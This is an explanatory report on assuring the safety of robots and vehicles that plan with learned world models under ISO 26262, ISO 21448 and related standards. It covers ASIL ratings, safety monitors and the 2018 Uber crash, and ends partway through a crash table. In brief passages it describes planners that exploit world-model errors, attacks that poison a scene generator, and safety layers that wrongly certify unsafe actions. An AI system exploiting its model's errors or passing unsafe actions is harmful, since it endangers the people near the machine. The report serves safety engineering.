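# Safety and security assurance for robots that plan with learned world models under ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434, IEC 62443 and ISO 10218

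## World models, the five standards and what a safety case must show

A learned world model is software that predicts how a machine's surroundings will change from their current state if the machine takes a given action. Engineers train it on recordings, mostly video, of robots and vehicles at work, instead of writing out the rules of motion. The machine can then compare the predicted results of several actions before carrying one out. Research groups have planned the movements of real robot arms this way. Developers also use world models to simulate traffic and produce training data.

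Makers of machines that can injure people rely on engineering standards to show that a product is acceptably safe. The five that matter most here are ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which cover the safety of road vehicles; ISO/SAE 21434, which covers their cybersecurity; ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots; and IEC 62443, which covers the security of industrial control systems. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, and SAE International is a professional body for vehicle engineers.) The standards committees did not write any of the five for a learned predictor that steers a machine.

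### How a robot acts on a prediction

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a compact example, V-JEPA 2-AC, which researchers at Meta built for a table-top arm with a two-finger gripper. One cycle of its loop runs as follows.

1. A camera takes a picture. An encoder, a neural network that the researchers had already trained on video, turns the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers each, some 360,000 numbers in all. This list is the latent state. The encoder does the same to a photograph of the finished task, the goal image.
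2. The planner, the part that picks the action, draws 800 candidate actions at random. Each consists of seven numbers: how far the hand should move and turn in three dimensions, and how far the gripper should open or close.
3. For each candidate the world model computes the latent state that should follow. That is a predicted future. It can cover one step or a chain of them.
4. The planner scores every predicted future by its distance from the goal, keeps the best candidates, draws new ones close to them, and repeats this ten times.
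5. The arm carries out the first action of the winning plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

The score in step 4 is a single formula:

$$E(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s,z)-z_g\rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is the current latent state, $s$ is the arm's pose, $z_g$ is the encoded goal image and $P$ is the world model's prediction $T$ steps ahead. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The planner looks for the actions that make $E$ smallest.

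The formula has no term for harm. It scores only the last predicted state, so a path that brushes a person's hand scores the same as one that avoids it if both end in the same state. To keep the arm clear of people, developers have to add either another term to the score or a safety layer, a separate component that can stop or change the planner's action before it reaches the motors.

Protection against a moving person also has to come from something much faster than the planner. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose one action on a single graphics card. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled the same kind of loop up to a model with 8 billion parameters and spread the search over several processors. A multi-step plan still takes several seconds, which they state is not real time. A person can walk up to the arm while it plans.

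### A planner, a safety check and a source of test data

Onboard planning, as in the loop above, is one use of a world model. For this use, the safety case must show that the chosen action is safe. Good average predictions are not enough to show this, because the planner searches for the best score, and the best-scoring of 800 candidates may rank first because of a prediction error in its favour. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a planner that exploits the model's errors and assigns high value to plans that would never succeed in reality. A model can be accurate on ordinary recordings and still be wrong about the plan the search selects.

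A world model can also serve as a safety check that predicts where a proposed action leads and rejects it if the predicted future is dangerous. *When World Models Lie* (2026) formalizes this with a set of latent states that count as failure, a function $V(z)$ that rates how safe the state $z$ is under the model's predictions, and a filter that acts on that rating. If the predictions are wrong, $V$ is wrong too, and the filter either blocks harmless actions or, worse, passes dangerous ones. The paper's remedy is to estimate the prediction error from live observations and correct $V$ accordingly. This should help with persistent errors, but it can do less about the first bad prediction in a new situation because the observations that would expose it have not arrived yet.

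*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident wrong prediction that makes an unsafe action look certified. A safety case should report the false-safe rate, the share of actions predicted to be safe that turned out to be unsafe. It should also show where the safety layer gets its data. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a pallet that blocks the camera. If the planner and the safety layer both depend on that camera, the safety layer can confirm the planner's mistake.

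A world model used off board does not control a robot. Developers use it to generate scenes for training or testing other systems, including rare and dangerous scenes that nobody wants to stage. If the generated world oversimplifies friction, visibility or human movement, a robot may pass its tests in simulation and then fail in operation. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* points out that a flawed environment can affect every system trained in it and every certificate that relies on it. It therefore proposes that deployers validate the environment for its intended use beforehand. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker who poisons one generator can cause it to produce many poisoned training examples for models that were never exposed to the original attack.

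One model may do all three jobs, but each job needs its own evidence. For example, a low false-safe rate in a warehouse does not establish that the same model generates realistic traffic.

### Standards, laws and safety cases

A standard is a document in which a committee of specialists sets out agreed terms, requirements and methods. The foreword to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) refers to "the voluntary nature of standards", which is the main way they differ from laws. A company that ignores a standard faces no penalty from ISO, but a law, a regulator or a customer's contract can make compliance compulsory, and a court may treat the standard as a measure of ordinary care.

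*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, distinguishes "horizontal" standards, which apply to a technology wherever it is used, from "vertical" ones, which apply to a single domain. Functional safety means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in electronic and programmable systems. IEC 61508, which covers functional safety, is horizontal, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, is vertical.

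The National Academies describe a common process for work under these standards. Engineers list the hazards, judge how likely and how severe each one is, choose safeguards, write safety requirements, build the system, and test both that it meets the requirements and that it is fit for its purpose. They then monitor it in service and document every change. A safety case brings the results together in a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example of a standard built around such arguments. It requires evidence and reasoning to support every safety claim.

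Suppose a factory places a robot arm beside a workbench. The top claim in the safety case might be that the arm will not strike a worker hard enough to injure them. This is supported by a narrower claim that the safety layer halts the arm whenever a person comes within a set distance. The evidence for the narrower claim is measured stopping times and sensor tests, but it is only sufficient on the assumption that nobody approaches faster than, say, two metres per second. If someone runs, the claim fails even though the measurements are still correct. The assumptions therefore need as much attention as the test results, and someone has to check during operation whether they still hold.

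### The five standards

ISO and IEC sell the full texts and offer mostly scopes, contents lists and some definitions for free, so the table gives the subject and general method of each standard, not the wording of its clauses. The last three rows use the editions current in 2025.

| Standard | Kind of harm | Machines | Edition | Central method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | Series-production road vehicles, except mopeds | Second, 2018; third in draft | Rate each hazard, assign an integrity level, meet the requirements of that level |
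| ISO 21448 | Hazards when nothing is broken but the specification or performance falls short | Series-production road vehicles, except mopeds | First, 2022; revision begun in 2025 | Find the circumstances that expose a weakness, test them, judge the remaining risk |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Harm from cyberattacks on vehicle electronics | Road vehicles | First, 2021 | Threat analysis and risk assessment across the vehicle's life |
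| IEC 62443 | Harm from cyberattacks on control systems | Industrial automation and control systems | A series; each part has its own date (part 3-3: 2013; part 4-2: 2019; part 2-1: 2024) | Divide the plant into zones, set a security level for each, control the links between them |
| ISO 10218 | Injury to people from industrial robots | Part 1: robots; part 2: robot applications and cells | Both parts 2025 | Risk assessment, then protective measures and safety functions |

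Two of these standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, are under revision. ISO's catalogue entry for part 7 of the next ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, shows a working draft whose comment period has closed. The Serbian standards institute's record of an ISO draft in the same series shows the same stage, dated 3 March 2026. ISO lists part 1, the vocabulary, at a later stage, as a Draft International Standard, so the parts may be on different schedules. The 2018 edition remains current until the new one appears. The revision of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute.

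ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has failed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers call SOTIF, does. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Suppose a car brakes too late because its world model mispredicted a cyclist. This could fall under any of three standards, depending on whether a memory chip failed, the model was not good enough, or someone had tampered with it, even though the wrong prediction may look identical in all three cases.

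### Why a world model fits them badly

For an ordinary component, an engineer writes down what it should do and a tester checks its behaviour against that text. A learned component has no such text, and the National Academies say that its set of training examples is the specification. V-JEPA 2-AC's training set is just under 62 hours of video of one type of arm, and RoboJEPA's is 15,022 hours from 12 robot platforms. An inspector could not look up a requirement such as "slow down near a hand" in either set.

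Collecting more data would not complete the specification, because no data set contains every combination of inputs. As the National Academies explain, safety therefore rests on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that the right response to a situation between two in the training data should lie between the two known responses. Engineers also cannot easily state the missing requirements in words. For example, it is unclear how to specify, in terms of the pixels of an image, that the image contains a car.

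An investigator who examined the latent state of V-JEPA 2-AC would find 360,000 numbers and no entry for "cup" or "person". Zholus and colleagues trained a separate decoder that turns RoboJEPA's latent states back into video, which helps in comparing models. But the encoder processes only every fourth frame, so the decoder has to generate the three frames in between. A reviewer who watches the video therefore sees the model's prediction mixed with content the decoder added.

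The last difficulty is that errors grow with the length of the prediction. To look two steps ahead, the model takes its own first prediction as input for the second, mistakes included. A simple bound shows the effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest fresh error in any single step and $L$ the factor by which the model can stretch an error already present in its input. After $H$ steps the total error $e_H$ satisfies

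$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1}).$$

With $L=1$, the error after ten steps is at most ten times the one-step error. With $L=1.2$, the limit is about 26 times. If $L$ is below 1, the limit levels off as steps are added. $L$ is hard to establish for a network of this size across every situation the robot may encounter.

Zholus and colleagues first trained their models to run on their own output for only two steps. On a simulated task in which a robot arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance, smaller models then often beat larger ones, even though prediction error on held-out recordings fell steadily with training compute. When they trained the models to run for ten steps instead, success on the task rose predictably with compute. They raised the image resolution at the same time, so the longer runs may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the first result supports a warning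 in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that prediction accuracy and usefulness for decisions are separate properties.

The robot replans after every action, so each prediction starts from a new camera image, which limits the effect of prediction errors. This helps after a missed grasp, but not once the arm has begun a movement it cannot stop in time. The error is also hard to use in a safety case because RoboJEPA measures it as a distance between vectors in latent space, with no conversion into centimetres or newtons.

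### Predicting and assuring

Jie Zou, a research fellow at the University of York, distinguishes prediction from assurance in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026). Prediction estimates how the world is likely to develop, while assurance builds justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe within its operating limits. She argues that a better predictor does not by itself supply the operating limits, assumptions and safety constraints, because these are usually outside the world model.

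V-JEPA 2-AC moved the arm to its target in all 20 of its simple reaching trials, ten in each of two laboratories. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and only under conditions like those in the two laboratories. A safety case would need to show a far lower rate. It would also need to count harmful events such as collisions with people, because an arm can hit somebody and still reach its target.

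Zou's second argument is that correlations do not show the effects of an intervention. A model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to safety when visibility drops. The argument is slightly too broad for V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA, which take the robot's action as an input and predict what would follow from different actions. It applies better to things the robot does not control, such as a dirty lens, a wet floor or a worker who changes his routine. The models have no input for those, and their predictions may go wrong without any outward sign.

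Checking such conditions during operation is also hard. A system's operational design domain is the range of places, weather, speeds and traffic in which it is meant to work, and a safety case normally assumes that the machine stays inside it. The National Academies observe that the detector that flags when a machine has left the domain is often a learned component that makes errors too, and that its validity depends on assumptions nobody can test before deployment.

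The York group proposes writing the conditions into a different kind of model. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) describes an interpretable, machine-verifiable representation of the circumstances under which a system can operate safely. An assessor could read such a model, which is an advantage over 360,000 unlabelled numbers. Somebody must still identify the right circumstances to include, and any condition they overlook will also be missing from the safety case.

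## ISO 26262 and a worked example of a learned component in a car

Work under ISO 26262 begins with the item definition, which describes what the system does in the vehicle and where its boundaries are. Engineers judge every later finding against this text, so a gap in it carries through to the finished car. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and gives potholes as an example of such a gap. If the item definition does not require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and no safety requirement follows from it.

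### From a hazard to an integrity level

Next, the engineers list the ways the system can malfunction and combine each with driving situations to identify hazardous events, such as "no braking" together with "pedestrian crossing a city street". They rate each event on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes as follows.

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
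- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). It rates how often the car is in the situation, and has nothing to do with how often the brakes fail.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and rates whether an average driver could still avoid the harm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the top class as "difficult to control or uncontrollable".

The sum of the three numbers gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL:

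$$S+E+C=10 \Rightarrow \text{ASIL D},\qquad 9 \Rightarrow \text{C},\qquad 8 \Rightarrow \text{B},\qquad 7 \Rightarrow \text{A}$$

A sum of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL. Engineers write QM (quality management) instead, because ordinary quality control is enough.

If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian on a city street, the pedestrian may die, so severity is S3. City streets are an everyday situation, so exposure is E4. *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark of hazard ratings, uses the same two values as rules of thumb for pedestrians and urban roads. If nobody is watching the road, controllability is C3, the three ratings add up to 10, and the hazard gets ASIL D, the highest level. If the engineers can show that an attentive driver would usually brake in time, they might argue for C2 or C1, which would lower the level to ASIL C or B, respectively.

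This is why driver assistance is much easier to approve than automated driving. In the lane-keeping system that Werling and colleagues use as an example, a violent steering movement is uncontrollable and gets ASIL D, but a simple limit on the steering force prevents it without any camera or learned component. A gentle drift usually gets QM because the driver can correct it. Once the driver is allowed to look away, as in BMW's system, every component that detects a danger or reacts to it has to meet much stricter requirements.

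The ratings are judgements, so two teams may disagree. *SAFARI* includes a baseline of fixed rules that use only simple features, such as the type of road and who is at risk. The baseline did better than 12 of 18 language-model configurations on severity but worse than all 18 on exposure, so exposure seems to depend on more than the type of road. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) gives engineers a common method with example results, though only for collision hazards in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes.

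The engineers then write a safety goal for every event with an ASIL. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes these goals as the top-level requirements from which all others follow. Here the goal might be "The car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its path (ASIL D)."

### Numbers for hardware, methods for software

The ASIL determines how strict the rest of the work has to be, but in different ways for hardware and software. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, explain that hardware at the higher levels must stay below a numerical failure rate and detect a set share of its own faults. For software, which has no such target, developers follow methods that depend on the ASIL, such as coding guidelines, automatic analysis of the source code and deliberately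 injecting faults.

The standard lists these methods in tables that mark each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives an example on error handling in software. Graceful degradation is the only mechanism highly recommended at ASIL C, while both it and independent parallel redundancy are highly recommended at ASIL D.

The difference makes sense for ordinary programs. A chip wears out at random, while a programming error is present from the start and can be removed once somebody finds it. Developers cannot eliminate perception errors in the same way. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. Testers will always find cases that violate it. Developers can make those cases rarer, but no repair makes the requirement hold under every new combination of light,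 clothing and weather. Werling and colleagues conclude that ISO 26262 is poorly suited to any component with non-negligible uncertainty, except for random hardware failures.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and finds the most comprehensive guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, the publicly available specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work by the cause of the error. If a memory fault corrupts a network's stored weights, developers follow an adapted ISO 26262. If the network is intact but misses signs in fog, they follow an extended ISO 21448, which has them search for such triggering conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which the vehicle's engineers do first to set the requirements for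 the AI component.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

One month later, BSI, the British standards body, published an example of how this works, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). The example is a network that finds stop signs in frames from a car's video camera. A first step evens out the light and can reject frames that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera. The network then draws a box around each sign and labels it. The result goes into a database of nearby objects that the decision software uses.

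The detector has to meet three safety requirements.

1. It correctly detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, it reports none, with a probability above 99 per cent per frame.
3. It places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers come from an analysis of how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, but Hawkins does not give that figure. Werling and colleagues consider this step the hard one. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains how to do this for a car without a supervising driver.

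The first requirement also does not limit how missed frames are distributed across signs. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector that misses one frame in twenty of each sign meets the 95 per cent requirement, and so does a detector that never sees one sign in twenty. The missed frames are harmless in the first case, but in the second the car drives through junctions whose signs it never detected. Hawkins has the system architect decide how many detections each sign needs, which helps, but the error rate per frame still cannot distinguish the two detectors.

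Developers cannot train a network directly on "within 1.2 metres", so Hawkins converts the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false alarms and the overlap between the drawn box and the true one. Someone must then show that reaching 0.90 means meeting all three requirements, because overlap is measured in pixels and the third requirement is in metres. A second machine-learning requirement applies the 0.90 minimum across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

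The five data requirements are that the images resemble those from the car's own camera, show only signs used on British roads, have boxes around each whole sign even where part of it is hidden, contain equal numbers of samples of each sign, and cover every viable combination of the listed conditions. The data set used has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of signs. The team removed signs that do not exist in Britain, merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed limit signs. Because Germans drive on the right, most signs are also on the opposite side of the picture from where they would be in Britain, and this difference is harder to remove.

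The last data requirement is hard to meet. The six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and 52,000 images across 43 classes average about 1,200 per class. Even if many combinations are not viable, most of the others would have at most one image per class. Hawkins checks how the conditions are distributed, finds too little heavy rain, and fills the gap with synthetic images, using simple formulas for fog and a generative model for rain and glare.

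The team starts with a network from an autonomous truck and trains many candidate models. It sets aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for testing, keeps the models that meet both machine-learning requirements and picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. A development log records each choice and the reason for it. People who were not involved in development then assemble a separate verification set with extra images of extreme conditions, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The chosen model's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

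The fog test is meant to check that the detector is no worse than a competent human driver. However, a haze level of 0.5 is an image filter setting, so somebody still has to relate it to what a driver can see. If the detector turns out too weak, Hawkins suggests going back to the vehicle's engineers, who could limit how much fog the car may drive in.

The assurance argument develops alongside this work in five parts, which cover the safety requirements, the machine-learning version of those requirements, the data, the model and the verification. A reader can trace the claim that the detector is safe down to the haze test. The example goes through the process only once, leaves hardware faults to other work and stops before validation in the vehicle.

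### The same steps for a world model

Suppose the developers replace the detector with a world model that predicts where pedestrians and vehicles will be over the next few seconds, given what the car does. Much of Hawkins's procedure carries over unchanged, including the hazard analysis, the independent verification team, the development log, the check that the training images match the camera, and the tests in haze.

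A model that predicts pedestrians' movements is hard to test against labels. A person can mark a stop sign in an image, but the label for a pedestrian's position three seconds later has to come from the rest of the recording. Obtaining it takes little manual work, but the recording shows only the future that happened. If the model gave a pedestrian at the kerb a 30 per cent probability of crossing and the pedestrian waited, that single outcome doesn't show whether the probability was accurate. Testers would need many similar scenes to see whether pedestrians crossed in about 30 per cent of them. ISO/PAS 8800 offers limited help, as its contents list places the derivation of AI safety requirements under supervised learning, which uses labels.

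The position requirement also needs a time horizon. A car at 50 km/h takes about two seconds of hard braking to stop, so the planner has to plan at least that far ahead. If the model misjudges a pedestrian's speed by 0.5 metres per second, the predicted position is off by half a metre after one second and by 1.5 metres after three, which exceeds the 1.2-metre limit. This calculation excludes the further error that builds up as the model feeds its own errors back into later steps.

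The most serious difference is that the car's own actions can change what the model has to predict. A stop sign stays where it is whatever the car does, but a pedestrian may step out because the car slows down. The model must therefore predict the results of actions that the recordings do not contain. Human drivers rarely keep accelerating towards a person, so there is little data on the actions a planner has to reject.

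*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two areas. The training recordings never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted a route through that area, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A safety check based on this wrong prediction would have approved the route.

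The statistical evidence is also weaker, because each moment in a drive depends on all the earlier ones. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate their method on whole trajectories instead of single steps. By the same logic, 52,000 frames from a few hundred drives are closer to a few hundred independent samples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing assurance method for machine learning, to components that learn to act. Such components are closer to a planner than Hawkins's detector is, but the adapted method only organizes the assurance argument and does not produce the missing data.

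A world model that only generates test scenes falls outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. According to ISO, the document does not cover the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, though developers may use it as a reference where nothing more specific exists.

### Dividing the requirement between a planner and a safety layer

If nobody can show that the learned planner meets ASIL D, the engineers can try to split the requirement between two components. This is called ASIL decomposition, and ISO 26262 allows it if each component can meet the safety goal alone and the two are sufficiently independent. An ASIL D requirement may be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. With the last option, the planner needs no ASIL, but the safety layer must meet ASIL D.

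*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a lighter arrangement, in which a simpler monitor, verified to ASIL B for example, checks a learned component that performs an ASIL D function and triggers a safe state when that component fails. A small monitor is much easier to verify than a network. But decomposing ASIL D this way also requires a second ASIL B element, which must be either the learned component or something else that can keep the pedestrian safe when the monitor does not.

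Independence is what makes the arithmetic work, as an example from Werling and colleagues shows. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that the car fails to brake is

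$$p=p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx 1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

Testing the combined system as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. If a common cause, such as heavy spray, blinds two of the sensors in one encounter out of 1,000, the failure probability rises to about 1 in 1,000, some ninety times higher, and the advantage is gone. Even a common cause that occurs once in 100,000 encounters would nearly double the original failure probability. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis and examine dependence between the sensors separately. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that checks whether the redundant parts are independent while the system runs.

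### A safety layer that reads the planner's latent state

In a robot with a world model, the safety layer that needs the least extra compute is a small classifier that reads the planner's latent state and judges whether the proposed action is safe. Because it shares the planner's encoder, it is about as far from independent as a safety layer can be. If the encoder gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same latent state, no amount of training will let a classifier that reads that state tell them apart.

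Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested how much this matters. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The camera image shows the block, but the ball's position and speed give no information about it. They built three safety layers that could each refuse an action and brake instead. The first read the planner's latent state. The second read the latent state of a world model that had also learned to predict safety labels. The third had its own encoder, trained only on those labels. They set each layer's threshold so that it should accept at most about 2 per cent of dangerous actions.

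They also prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other.

| The safety layer reads | Dangerous actions accepted | Accepted when the block was the danger | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| A latent state trained jointly on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
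| Its own encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The first safety layer did not distinguish between the two scenes in any pair. It refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both, including the one with the collision, in the other 116. The encoder's input image showed the block, but the encoder discarded that information, presumably because the block contributed little to predicting the next latent state. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped.

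The overall error rate does not show any of this. All three safety layers accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions, because most of the danger comes from the walls. The false-safe rate does not show it either. Calculated roughly from the published shares, it is about half a per cent both for the layer that cannot detect the block and for the layer with its own encoder. A safety case would have to report error rates separately for each kind of hazard.

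Making the safety layer independent, with a separate encoder, also made the robot more useful. The planner reached 72 per cent of its reachable goals both with this layer and with no safety layer, compared with 39 per cent with the first layer. However, the robot touched a wall in 6 per cent of episodes with the separate encoder, compared with 1 per cent with the first layer.

This result covers one maze and one world model, and the 2 per cent limit holds for random actions like those in the recordings. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to actions chosen by a planner, which are the ones that matter for robots that plan, to future work. A second encoder also cannot recover what a blocked camera did not capture.

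The live error estimate in *When World Models Lie* would also miss the block if the encoder left it out of both the predicted and the observed latent state, because the two states would then match.

### The two driving stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

Carmakers already promote the idea of pairing a learned driver with a conventional safety layer. NVIDIA, whose software assists the driver in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, describes an end-to-end AI stack for the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution.

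If that is accurate, the design goes further towards independence than a classifier on the planner's latent state. But the description comes from NVIDIA. The chief executive of Mercedes-Benz, whom Kani quotes, praises the car's safety rating and the companies' five years of collaboration but does not mention the two stacks. NVIDIA does not explain in its posts which sensors the stacks share, which stack prevails when they disagree, or what ASIL either of them has. The ASIL D that Kani mentions belongs to DriveOS 6.0, the operating system underneath. That is an achievement, but it concerns whether the computer runs the driving software correctly, which does not ensure that the software's predictions are right.

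The CLA system is also Level 2, so the driver must supervise it constantly, and the pedestrian hazard's controllability depends partly on the driver. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, reports the same pair of stacks for a car intended to support future robotaxis. In a robotaxi, the driver would no longer count toward the controllability rating, and the evidence for independence would have to be much stronger.

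### Whether a learned component can reach a high level itself

Engineers disagree on whether decomposition is necessary or only convenient. Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and TÜV Rheinland, argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that many machine-learning models are statistical models and that assessors can treat them as such. Each safety integrity level has a budget for dangerous random failures, part of which could go to the model's wrong outputs and the rest to the hardware.

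Unlike a chip, which can fail at random, an ordinary detector makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same image, so its failure rate depends on how often such images occur. A rate measured in Munich in June may not apply in Oslo in December. ISO 26262 also sets no target failure rate for software, so a carmaker following Braband and Schäbe would have no figure to compare the network's rate with.

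BMW's experience is the best argument on their side. Werling and colleagues quantified the uncertainty of the components, learned or not, and used simulation to propagate it to the whole vehicle, and the system obtained regulatory approval. However, they relied on a redundant design and narrow operating conditions, so they did not have to prove that one network was good enough alone. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) cites another precedent, the SMIRK project, which produced a complete safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system, though such a case is not equivalent to an ASIL D rating for the network.

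*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications at all. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews the software requirements of ISO 26262 and proposes changes for machine learning. The standard's third edition may take up some of this work. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL expected the new edition to tailor the software part to machine learning and to appear in 2027.

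A failure budget is defensible for a component like the stop-sign detector if its developers can sample the roads on which it will work. It is much harder to defend for a world model inside a planner, because the planner's search favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The error rate on recorded drives is therefore weak evidence of the error rate on the actions the car actually takes. Until somebody measures that second rate, ASIL D for the planner itself looks unachievable, and the safety layer has to meet the requirement.

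### What developers have to record

Following ISO 26262 already produces a large file. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) requires documents for the item definition and the hazard analysis, and later parts add the safety requirements, test results and safety case. An investigator could look up why the engineers rated the pedestrian hazard S3, E4 and C3, and trace the safety goal down to a test. ISO/PAS 8800 adds the data requirements, the development process, and the model's known weaknesses and the conditions under which they appear.

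Scholz and colleagues note that ISO 26262 does not address failures specific to AI models, such as those caused by inadequate data. A developer could therefore comply with it without recording why the training set contained so little heavy rain. ISO/PAS 8800 formally closes that gap and also has clauses on collecting data in the field and reapproving a model after retraining.

Both files mainly describe the design. After a collision, they would show that the safety layer should have stopped the car for a pedestrian, and under which assumptions. They would not show which futures the planner compared in the two seconds before impact, what the safety layer blocked, or whether both relied on the same incorrect latent state.

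## ISO 21448 and the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own automated driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's record of how it had classified the woman and where it had predicted she would go.

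According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The hazard was therefore mainly an inadequate design, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. Uber could not have followed that standard, because ISO published the first version a year after the crash and limits its scope to production vehicles. The crash still illustrates the standard's main terms well.

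### Five seconds of changing predictions

The car had eight radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software processed their data in a fixed order. It detected an object, classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other, and assigned it a goal typical of that class. For example, an object in a traffic lane that was classified as a vehicle got the goal of driving along that lane. The software then combined the object's goal with its earlier positions to predict possible paths.

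When the software changed an object's class, it ignored all the object's earlier positions and started a new track. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could extrapolate such a pedestrian's crossing path from their measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

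| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
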